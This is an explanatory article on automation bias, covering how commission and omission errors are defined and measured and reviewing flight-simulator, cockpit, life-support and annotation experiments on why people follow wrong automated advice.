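# Automation bias in AI-assisted decisions: following wrong suggestions and overlooking missing options

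## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a suggestion from an automated decision aid instead of checking and weighing the other information available. A decision aid is any system that alerts, recommends or ranks while a person makes the decision, such as a cockpit warning system, prescribing software or an AI assistant. A flawed aid can mislead its user by suggesting something that the facts contradict, or by leaving out something the user needed to consider.

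A person makes a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong suggestion although other available information contradicts it. Suppose a 29-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain low in her abdomen. She has undiagnosed ovarian torsion, meaning an ovary has twisted and cut off its own blood supply, and surgeons have only hours to save it. The hospital's AI assistant suggests ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy growing outside the womb, but the physician already has a negative blood test for pregnancy, which all but rules out that diagnosis. If the physician starts treating an ectopic pregnancy anyway, that is a commission error.

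In a second version of the story, the assistant instead offers a list: appendicitis, kidney stone and urinary infection. All three can cause such pain and deserve a test, but torsion is missing. The physician tests for each condition, finds nothing and sends the patient home with painkillers. The list is an incomplete suggestion, meaning advice that leaves out an option the user should consider. It contains no false statement, so checking each item cannot reveal the omission.

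The closest established term for the missed torsion is "omission error", though its original meaning is narrower. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, used it for people who "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". For example, a gauge moves into the red, the monitoring software raises no alarm, and the operator, who could have read the gauge, does nothing. Applying the term to a missing diagnosis extends it, because the physician had to think of torsion from her own training rather than look at an instrument in front of her, and she already had several sensible things to do from the list.

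The classic error rests on inferring from the lack of an alarm that nothing is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for assessing AI support in clinics, proposes the name "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert or a low risk score as positive evidence that the patient is safe. A missing alert is good evidence if the detector catches nearly every case. It becomes a problem when clinicians rely on it just as much without considering how many cases the detector misses, overall or in patients like the one they are treating.

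Some medical papers define omission errors differently. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, uses the term for cases where a physician rejects a correct diagnosis because she assumes the AI is free of errors and misses or ignores its faults. This definition does not require the aid to have failed to flag an event. Replacing a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one is closer to what the aviation researchers called a commission error. Anyone comparing omission rates across papers therefore needs to check how each paper defines the term.

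The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s, including NASA-funded experiments by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Mosier and colleagues described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The term has nearly the same meaning when applied to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes users who rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information".

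*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if contrary information was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may show automation bias. Without any contradictory evidence, following the instruction would be a mistake but not a biased one. The paper also excludes errors that people make under an unreasonable workload.

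They divide the remaining cases into a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the user knows of it and follows the aid anyway. In the ectopic pregnancy case, a physician who never opened the test result would show the weak form, and one who read it but trusted the assistant more would show the strong form. Both make the same commission error, so a study would have to record what each of them looked at, as well as counting wrong answers, to distinguish the two forms. The strict definition is also hard to apply to incomplete suggestions. Under it, the missed torsion counts as automation bias only if evidence available to the physician pointed towards it, which is harder to judge than whether a pregnancy test was negative.

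### Related terms

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's output, and it exists whether or not anyone acts on that output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which may later diagnose dengue too often and neglect the more common influenza and colds. Automation bias occurs if the person using the tool accepts those diagnoses without checking them. Either bias can occur without the other, because even an unbiased system makes mistakes that a careless user will follow, and an alert user may catch a biased system's mistakes. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, makes the same distinction and treats automation bias as something that arises when people process automated output.

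Complacency means monitoring the instruments less often than the task demands, typically while other work competes for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors, which result mostly from failing to look at the gauge. Reduced monitoring explains less about the physician who has read the negative test and still treats an ectopic pregnancy, because she saw the result but gave it too little weight.

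Anchoring draws a person's judgment toward the first value or answer they saw, whatever its source. Even a colleague's guess or an irrelevant number can have this effect. To show that automation itself is responsible, a study would have to present the same wrong suggestion both with and without attributing it to a machine. Few researchers separate anchoring from automation bias this strictly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias.

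Others separate automation bias from anchoring by timing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment in which the investigators used the term "automation bias" when the AI's advice appeared before the radiologist's own decision, and "anchoring-related revision" when it appeared afterwards. The second label is a little odd. Anchoring usually means staying close to the first answer, which here is the radiologist's own, so it should make her less likely to adopt the AI's suggestion.

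Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Studies also need to measure under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, because a warning label that makes people distrust everything the aid suggests will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### How often right answers turn wrong

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the aid's advice and then answers again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe three competing schemes for naming these patterns. The schemes use even basic terms differently. In one, "beneficial over-reliance" means starting with a wrong answer, receiving right advice and accepting it.

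A clear sign of automation bias is that a person first answers correctly, then receives wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. It is good evidence that the advice did harm, because the person had already answered correctly. Researchers use different denominators to calculate the rate of negative consultations.

In an invented example, physicians judge whether a bone is broken in each of 100 X-rays. The AI's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. In those 20 cases, the physicians' answers before seeing the advice are right in 15 and wrong in 5. After seeing it, they abandon 6 of the 15 right answers and keep all 5 wrong ones.

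| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 right answers that turned wrong | All 100 cases | 6% |
| 6 right answers that turned wrong | 20 cases with wrong advice | 30% |
| 6 right answers that turned wrong | 15 cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 40% |
| 11 wrong final answers that match the advice | 20 cases with wrong advice | 55% |

All of these percentages describe the same physicians on the same afternoon. The 6% follows the method of Rosbach and colleagues, who divide by all AI-assisted evaluations. The 40% follows the method of von Felten and colleagues, who include only people whose first answer was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switches among the cases where the advice was wrong and differed from the first answer. For a yes-or-no question, these are the same 15 cases. When there are more than two possible answers, they also include cases where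 the first answer was wrong but different from the advice. The 55% includes the 5 cases in which physician and AI made the same mistake independently, where it is impossible to tell whether the advice had any influence.

The choice of denominator also determines whether the rate changes with the number of AI errors. Suppose the AI errs in 40 cases instead of 20 and the physicians behave as before, so that they have 30 right first answers at risk and give up 12. The rate over all cases doubles from 6% to 12%, while the rate among right first answers stays at 40%. In experiments, researchers often decide how many errors to plant, so their choice can change the rate over all cases even when the physicians' behavior doesn't change.

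Dividing by the cases with wrong advice makes the rate depend on the participants' skill. Suppose novices start with only 5 right answers in the 20 cases and give up 2 of them. Their rate is 10%, against 30% for the more skilled physicians, so the novices look less biased even though both groups gave up 40% of their right answers. The narrow denominator, which counts only the answers that were right at first, is better for measuring how readily people yield to wrong advice. A hospital that wants to know how many patients in a hundred will be harmed by automation bias needs the broad denominator and the error rate of the AI system it actually uses.

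Two other common measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, reveal little about automation bias on their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. Calculating them for the example also requires the 80 cases with right advice. Suppose the physicians' first answer is right in 60 of these cases and wrong in 20, and they keep all 60 right answers and correct 14 of the wrong ones. The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's, is then 85%. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer, is 20 out of 35, or 57%. Neither separates the 14 useful switches from the 6 harmful ones. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, so an aid can improve overall results while causing new errors.

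### How far estimates move

Scoring numerical answers as simply right or wrong loses information. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. Under such a rule, a shift from 26% to 24% can count as an overturned answer, while a shift from 90% to 40% counts as no change.

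Weight of advice avoids the threshold. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60% and her final estimate is 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. If she had moved away from the advice, to 30%, the weight would be −0.5, and if she had gone past it, to 70%, the weight would be 1.5.

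The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, it can give misleadingly large weights. For example, a first estimate of 58%, advice of 60% and a final estimate of 63% give a weight of 2.5, which reflects a small fluctuation more than strong trust in the AI. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can distort the average. They use a variant that divides the size of the person's movement by that movement plus the remaining distance to the advice. This variant always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. If the advice is 60%, a pathologist who goes from 40% to 45% and one who goes from 40% to 30% both score 0.25, though only the first moved towards the advice.

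Another approach rearranges the formula to express the final estimate as a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, then estimates the weights by regression across many cases. This avoids the division by zero. But when the person and the machine judge from the same image, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes their influence hard to separate by regression.

None of these versions of the measure uses the true answer. A weight of 0.5 may be a sensible response to an independent adviser who is as good as oneself, so a positive weight alone is not evidence of bias. The measure is informative about automation bias only if it is calculated separately for cases in which the advice was wrong.

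### Why a study needs a baseline

In the X-ray study, 11 of the final answers in the 20 cases with wrong advice were errors, but 5 of those errors were already present in the first answers. If the study had recorded only the final answers, all 11 errors could have been blamed on the AI. A control group of similar physicians working without the AI would serve the same purpose as the first answers. If they made 5 errors on those 20 images, the difference of 6 would be the effect of the wrong advice.

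Neither kind of baseline is perfect. Asking for a first answer makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which may reduce the bias being measured. Many real systems do not require this step. First answers can also become less independent over a long session, since participants may absorb the AI's habits and apply them to the next case before they see new advice. Von Felten and colleagues accounted for trial order for this reason.

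Rosbach and colleagues collected the unaided estimates in a separate session, two weeks before the aided ones. Some of the changes between sessions may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, because a pathologist may judge the same image differently the second time even without AI. Using a control group avoids this problem but shows only average effects. If a wrong suggestion prompts a few people to think again and find the right answer, their gains offset some of the losses among those who followed it.

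Researchers cannot collect a first answer for classic omission errors, because people cannot give an opinion on an event they have not noticed. Skitka therefore presented the same events to people with and without a monitoring aid and compared how many each group missed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also uses a control condition, in which participants prescribe without decision support. Skitka could not make that comparison for commission errors, because people without an aid have no directive to follow.

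A control group matters most when suggestions are incomplete. Weight of advice does not apply, because a missing option gives the user no value to move towards. Asking for a first answer can hide the effect completely, because a physician who lists her own diagnoses before seeing the assistant's may well include torsion and still have it in front of her afterwards. The loss occurs when she sees the assistant's list first and never begins her own search. To detect it, a study has to compare how often physicians name the missing diagnosis with and without the assistant's list.

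## Flight-simulator experiments that established the two errors

Skitka gave students the same simulated flights with and without a monitoring aid to find out whether the aid makes people miss things. The experiment is the first of five in her report to NASA, and she published it in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from aviation and task monitoring as evidence of both omission and commission errors, but notes that the automation in them was not AI.

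### How the student experiment worked

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, each lasting a little over eight minutes. The software, developed at NASA, imitates an airline pilot's monitoring and steering work on a screen with four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle. This task never paused and took most of the student's attention. In another, a square travelled across a map, and the student pressed a red or blue button whenever it reached a red or blue triangle. A third part held gauges. If one gauge moved into its red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, and if three did so at once, the student had to press a reset button. If the student did not respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed.

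The last part of the screen showed the monitoring aid, which only half of the students had. It announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that all their other instruments were always accurate. In a questionnaire after the flights, all of them recalled that these instruments had been accurate.

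Each student faced 100 events, and the aid was right on 88 of them. It failed to report six others, and for the remaining six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted.

### Missed events and wrong directives

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Both groups had the same events and steering task, and only the aid differed, so the aid caused the extra misses.

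Skitka concludes that the errors do not result from "a general tendency toward complacency", by which she means carelessness that people would show with or without automation. Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" to mean reduced monitoring, which is still a likely explanation. Practice may also have contributed, because the unaided students had to find all 100 events themselves and so soon had far more experience of spotting a gauge in the red. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because Skitka measured button presses, not where the students looked.

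Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, so their accuracy was 59%, not the 65% given in Skitka's discussion and the report's abstract. The 65% matches another result, the share of wrong directives that students followed. The 1999 article seems to report both figures correctly. According to an account of it in the trade publication Aviation Today, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for those without it, and erred about 65% of the time when the aid gave a false prompt.

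On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students in this analysis, one followed none of them, nine followed five and nine followed all six. They could have discovered each mistake just by looking at another part of the same screen, which they knew to be accurate. Participants made the same errors in Skitka's follow-up with one- and two-person crews, where they followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events.

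The evidence on commission errors is weaker because the 65% rate at which people obeyed a wrong instruction has no unaided baseline. A wrong instruction from a fellow student might have had the same effect. Skitka's later written scenarios, which included an aircraft engine and a car, are relevant to this question. The students also had only seconds to respond and little reason to be careful, since pressing the wrong button could at worst lower their score.

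### A better average with new errors

Despite these errors, the aided students did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
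| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka does not report the 6.00, but it follows from the unaided total, apart from a rounding difference of 0.01. This value is expected, because students who received no wrong directive could not follow one. The aided column adds up exactly only if the students missed 2.44 of the unannounced events, which is further evidence that 59% is the right figure.

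The aid therefore led its users to make about eleven more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. That balance depends on the number of failures, which the experimenters chose. Per event, the students gained about 0.13 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about 0.5 when it failed. If they had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. This is a rough estimate, since people would probably rely less on an aid that failed that often. It also treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real cockpit one unnoticed engine fault could matter more than many correct routine responses.

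The unaided students responded to 97% of the six unannounced events (second row) but scored only 82% on the other 88 (first row), probably because the two sets were scored differently. Skitka wanted to know whether students had noticed the six unannounced events, so any response counted, even the wrong button. On the other 88, only the correct response counted. The unaided students seem to have noticed most events but often pressed the wrong button. If so, much of the aid's benefit came from its instructions about what to press, and less from drawing attention to events.

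Students with the aid did no better at the steering task than students without it, and the two groups rated the experiment as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high.

### What the students thought of the aid

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. They followed about two thirds of the wrong directives even though they believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong.

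Skitka also correlated the students' errors with their questionnaire answers. Students who thought a larger share of the directives had been wrong followed fewer wrong directives (r = −0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (r = −0.35). Students who thought the aid had missed events more often also made fewer errors of both kinds, but Skitka does not mark those correlations as significant.

In the text, however, Skitka writes that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the picture "somewhat contradictory". She appears to have misread the sign of the correlation. The students had estimated how often the aid failed, so a negative correlation means that those who thought it less reliable made fewer errors. Her reading would be correct only if she had reversed the estimates before calculating the correlation, and the table's labels don't suggest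 that she did.

On this reading, students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy or said that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation between offloading and commission errors was 0.66, the strongest in the table.

It is less clear whether distrust made some students check the gauges. The students gave their opinions after the flights, and those who had been checking all along would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so become more distrustful of it.

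### Professional pilots and the false fire alarm

Airline pilots might do better than the students, who had only two five-minute practice runs, because pilots have years of training in comparing instruments. But the information that contradicts an aid can be much harder to read in a real cockpit. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the controls in a different mode, where "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. This was not a commission error, because the crew had not received bad advice. But the number looked right to anyone who did not also check the mode, whereas the students could see at a glance that a gauge was in the red.

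*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots trained on "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had programmed the alerting system to announce an engine fire that did not exist. While preparing the pilots for the flight, they had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

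Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Ignorance of the procedure therefore cannot explain their error.

As with the students' commission errors, there is no unaided group to compare the shutdowns with. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that compared two levels of automation. In it, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. This supports the idea that automation makes such shutdowns more likely, but the pilots with paper checklists were not unaided, because a checklist is also a form of guidance.

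The pilots' explanations of their decisions were unreliable. Some justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire, but none of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like on the displays and tend to see what they expect.

That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing these pilots with novices in the same cockpit. It's also unclear when the false memories arose. A pilot might have misread the displays during the emergency, or might have acted on the alert alone and filled in the missing evidence later, when the researchers asked for reasons. Either way, interviews are a poor method for telling the weak form of automation bias from the strong form, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked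 the other indicators may never have looked at them.

In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots who saw contradictory information took longer over the diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and contradictory information made the effect of time pressure worse. Pilots feel they must act fast in an engine fire, which may partly explain why so few of them checked the alarm.

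### Whether accountability made pilots check

Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding pilots accountable reduces their errors. Psychologists had already found that accountability reduces many other biases in judgment. In the simulator, the demands the researchers imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

The researchers then looked at how accountable the pilots said they had felt, regardless of their group. Pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. An earlier conference abstract by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describes the same pattern in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots.

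Mosier takes these results to suggest that accountability encourages more careful analysis, but the evidence for that is thin. The researchers made the comparison only after seeing that the imposed demands had failed. Conscientious pilots may simply be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, and some pilots may have felt more accountable afterwards because they had checked a lot. In this experiment, only an internal sense of responsibility was associated with fewer errors, and an airline cannot directly give its pilots that sense, although it can impose accountability demands.

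## Studies of why people follow advice against facts they can see

In Skitka's flight simulator, students obeyed two thirds of the wrong directives even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. They may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have read them and trusted the aid more, which Skitka calls discounting. They may also have looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed.

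In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, not looking at the evidence is the weak form of automation bias and discounting it is the strong form. Looking at the evidence without taking it in fits neither form well, because the person has consulted it but doesn't know that it contradicts the aid.

The right remedy depends on why people follow wrong advice. Moving the gauges to a more prominent place might help people who don't look at them, but it would do little for people who read them and disbelieve them. Skitka thought that discounting the gauges in this way would be very difficult, if not impossible, to correct.

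### Scenarios that put both sources side by side

Skitka wrote three scenarios in which nobody could overlook the information that contradicted the computer. If people still favoured the computer, they had to be discounting the other source.

In the airplane version, 70 students imagined being a pilot who hears a loud bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students first had to answer questions to show they understood what each source recommended.

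Each student then chose 18 times which engine to turn off. Skitka stated how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90%), how often the gauges were right (the same three values) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Every combination came up once. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so an average of 0 meant no overall preference.

The average was 0.01, which means the students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was. When the two were equally reliable, they leaned slightly towards the computer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

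Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, not around zero. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically prefer automation and others prefer gauges. But many of these students may have used the reliability figures correctly and differed only in how they broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in another six, and the remaining six were ties. A student who always followed the more reliable source and broke every tie in favour of the computer would choose it 12 times out of 18, which gives a score of +0.33. Breaking every tie in favour of the gauges gives −0.33.

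Skitka also considered whether commission errors reflect a preference for action. In the simulator, the aid's wrong directives were to act, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. The airplane scenario could not test this, because following either source meant turning off an engine. In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended carrying on as before.

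Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop at once, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer reported none. The overall average was −0.01, so again students showed no general preference for the computer. In a safe neighbourhood, where stopping carried little risk, they tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop, but this preference disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood.

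In the nuclear version, 61 students acted as shift supervisor at a power plant, where either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed. In both cases, the students chose to shut down the reactor a little over two thirds of the time. Positive scores meant siding with the computer and negative scores meant siding with the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown, −0.38 when the gauges did, and 0.04 overall. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity.

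Skitka calls this an "action bias", though some of these choices were sensible. Suppose the reactor is as likely to be overheating as running normally before anyone checks the computer or the gauges, and the two sources make their errors independently. If a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31%. Cutting off electricity for some hours may well be better than taking that risk. The airline pilots may have reasoned similarly when they shut down an engine because of a false fire alarm, although they said afterwards that leaving it running would have been safer.

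The scenarios are good evidence that people don't automatically rank a computer above a gauge when they have both in mind and know how reliable each is. Skitka concludes from this that the simulator students had failed to check their gauges, but that conclusion is less secure. The scenario students had no joystick to steer and no gauge that would reset after ten seconds, and Skitka gave them reliability figures that users of real systems rarely have. Even if the simulator students didn't discount their gauges, they may have looked at them without taking in what they saw.

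### What operators had looked at before they erred

To find out why people follow advice against facts they can see, researchers need a record of what people inspected. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, obtained this record by hiding the evidence until participants chose to inspect it. In their study, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, the students had to identify it and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

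Students had to click on a tank, valve or graph to see the readings they needed for a diagnosis, and each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. A log of these clicks recorded which readings each student had opened before ordering a repair.

The students had learned to diagnose every fault by hand in a session of four and a half hours. Fourteen then worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 received automatic diagnoses, and some groups also had recommended actions or a system that carried them out. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

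The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Among the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The fault wasn't especially hard, so the aid's wrong diagnosis must have caused most of the errors. This comparison provides the unaided baseline that Skitka's evidence on commission errors lacked.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake, and the other 7 had skipped part of the check. This was unexpected, because earlier experiments with the same kind of task had suggested that most such errors came from incomplete checking.

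Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted the diagnosis took no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues infer that the second group looked at the readings without noticing that they conflicted with the diagnosis. But a student who noticed the conflict and quickly dismissed it would not have slowed down either.

The second experiment therefore included questions about what the students had seen. Another 88 engineering students worked with the most automated version of the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

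Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew all the facts that contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The actual flow was much lower. Their answers resemble the "phantom memories" of the pilots who recalled seeing signs of an engine fire. The log proves that these students had opened the reading, a kind of proof that the pilots' interviews could not provide. The questionnaire was not simply too hard, since only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings.

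Some of the four may still have read the low value correctly, overruled it and then misremembered it. Manzey and colleagues would have classed such a student as inattentive, when the student had actually discounted the value. Asking students immediately makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also cite an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight mode and still mistook the mode. That study and the timing in the first experiment both support the idea that people can look at something without taking it in, so the evidence is stronger than the four students' results alone would be.

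### How attention drifts away from the evidence

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers a model of how this happens. A person's readiness to be less attentive when using a particular aid depends on their attitudes to technology and on the aid itself, including how reliable it has been and how much of the task it performs. Circumstances such as other tasks and time pressure then determine how far their attention actually shifts. For example, an operator who has a reliable aid and must also fill in a carbon dioxide log has good reason to give more attention to the log.

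When an operator's attention shifts, she may open fewer readings, or she may still open them all but think less about what they show. Either way, she knows less about the state of the system. This does no visible harm while the aid is right, but she is likely to make a commission error if it gives a wrong diagnosis and an omission error if it misses a fault.

When a user checks an aid's suggestions less and nothing goes wrong, she saves effort with no apparent harm. Her trust grows, she checks even less, and each uneventful case reinforces the habit. Manzey and colleagues liken this process to "learned carelessness". If she notices a failure, she trusts the aid less and checks more. Improving an aid can therefore leave its users less prepared for the failures that remain, because they have fewer chances to discover that it can be wrong.

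The second experiment with the life-support system also tested this feedback. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some students received 5 correct diagnoses and others 20 before a final wrong one. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
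| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing one failure reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. They kept checking this much even as their trust recovered, which took about 20 correct diagnoses. This is the main reason for deliberately exposing people to failures during training. However, the difference in errors is only just statistically significant, because it rests on 11 people. With one more error among the students who had seen a failure, it would have missed the usual 5% threshold.

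The experiments by Manzey and colleagues provide stronger evidence that failures restore checking than that uneventful use gradually reduces it. Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but those who had received 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had received 5. Students also did not open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the first experiment, they stopped opening some readings that were useful but not essential, which may have been efficient. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that an effect that takes months or years to develop at work might not appear within a few hours in a laboratory.

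### When correcting the AI takes effort

Checking a suggestion takes effort, and so does acting on what one finds. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the effort of acting affected 2,784 people they recruited online. Participants saw tables from company reports with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

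Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. This extra requirement made people correct the AI less often and miss more of its errors. The added work may have made them careless, and Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement.

But people who had to enter the right figure also objected to fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Either way, the requirement did not reduce accuracy. If people had merely stopped checking, they should have become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

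A likelier explanation is that they wanted to be surer before objecting. The requirement may also have helped some of them directly, because someone who has to enter the right figure must search the table for it and may discover that the AI's figure was right. In a workplace where a missed error is much more serious than an unnecessary objection, requiring people to enter the right figure whenever they object could be harmful even though their average accuracy stays the same.

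Many participants also had trouble understanding the evidence. They caught 82% of errors where the AI's figure contained a slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% where it came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required applying the rules for which emissions count. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but the participants who missed the errors may have looked carefully and still not recognised the contradiction. All participants received AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistake unaided.

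Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how people handled the later ones, which seems to conflict with the strong effect of a single failure in the life-support simulator. But in the simulator, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair order, so students could see that there was a problem. The annotators had to recognise the early errors for themselves. Some probably never did, and so had little reason to become more careful.

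Participants with a less favourable attitude to AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate, although they raised more false objections. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Scepticism helped partly because four of the seven suggestions that the researchers scored were wrong. With an aid that is nearly always right, like the one in Skitka's simulator, the same attitude could have done more harm through false objections than good through caught errors.

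### Doubts that remain after rejecting advice

Discounting can occur even when people don't follow the aid, since conflicting advice can make them less sure of an answer they keep. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes how the experiment worked.

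After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction, without basing it on any analysis.

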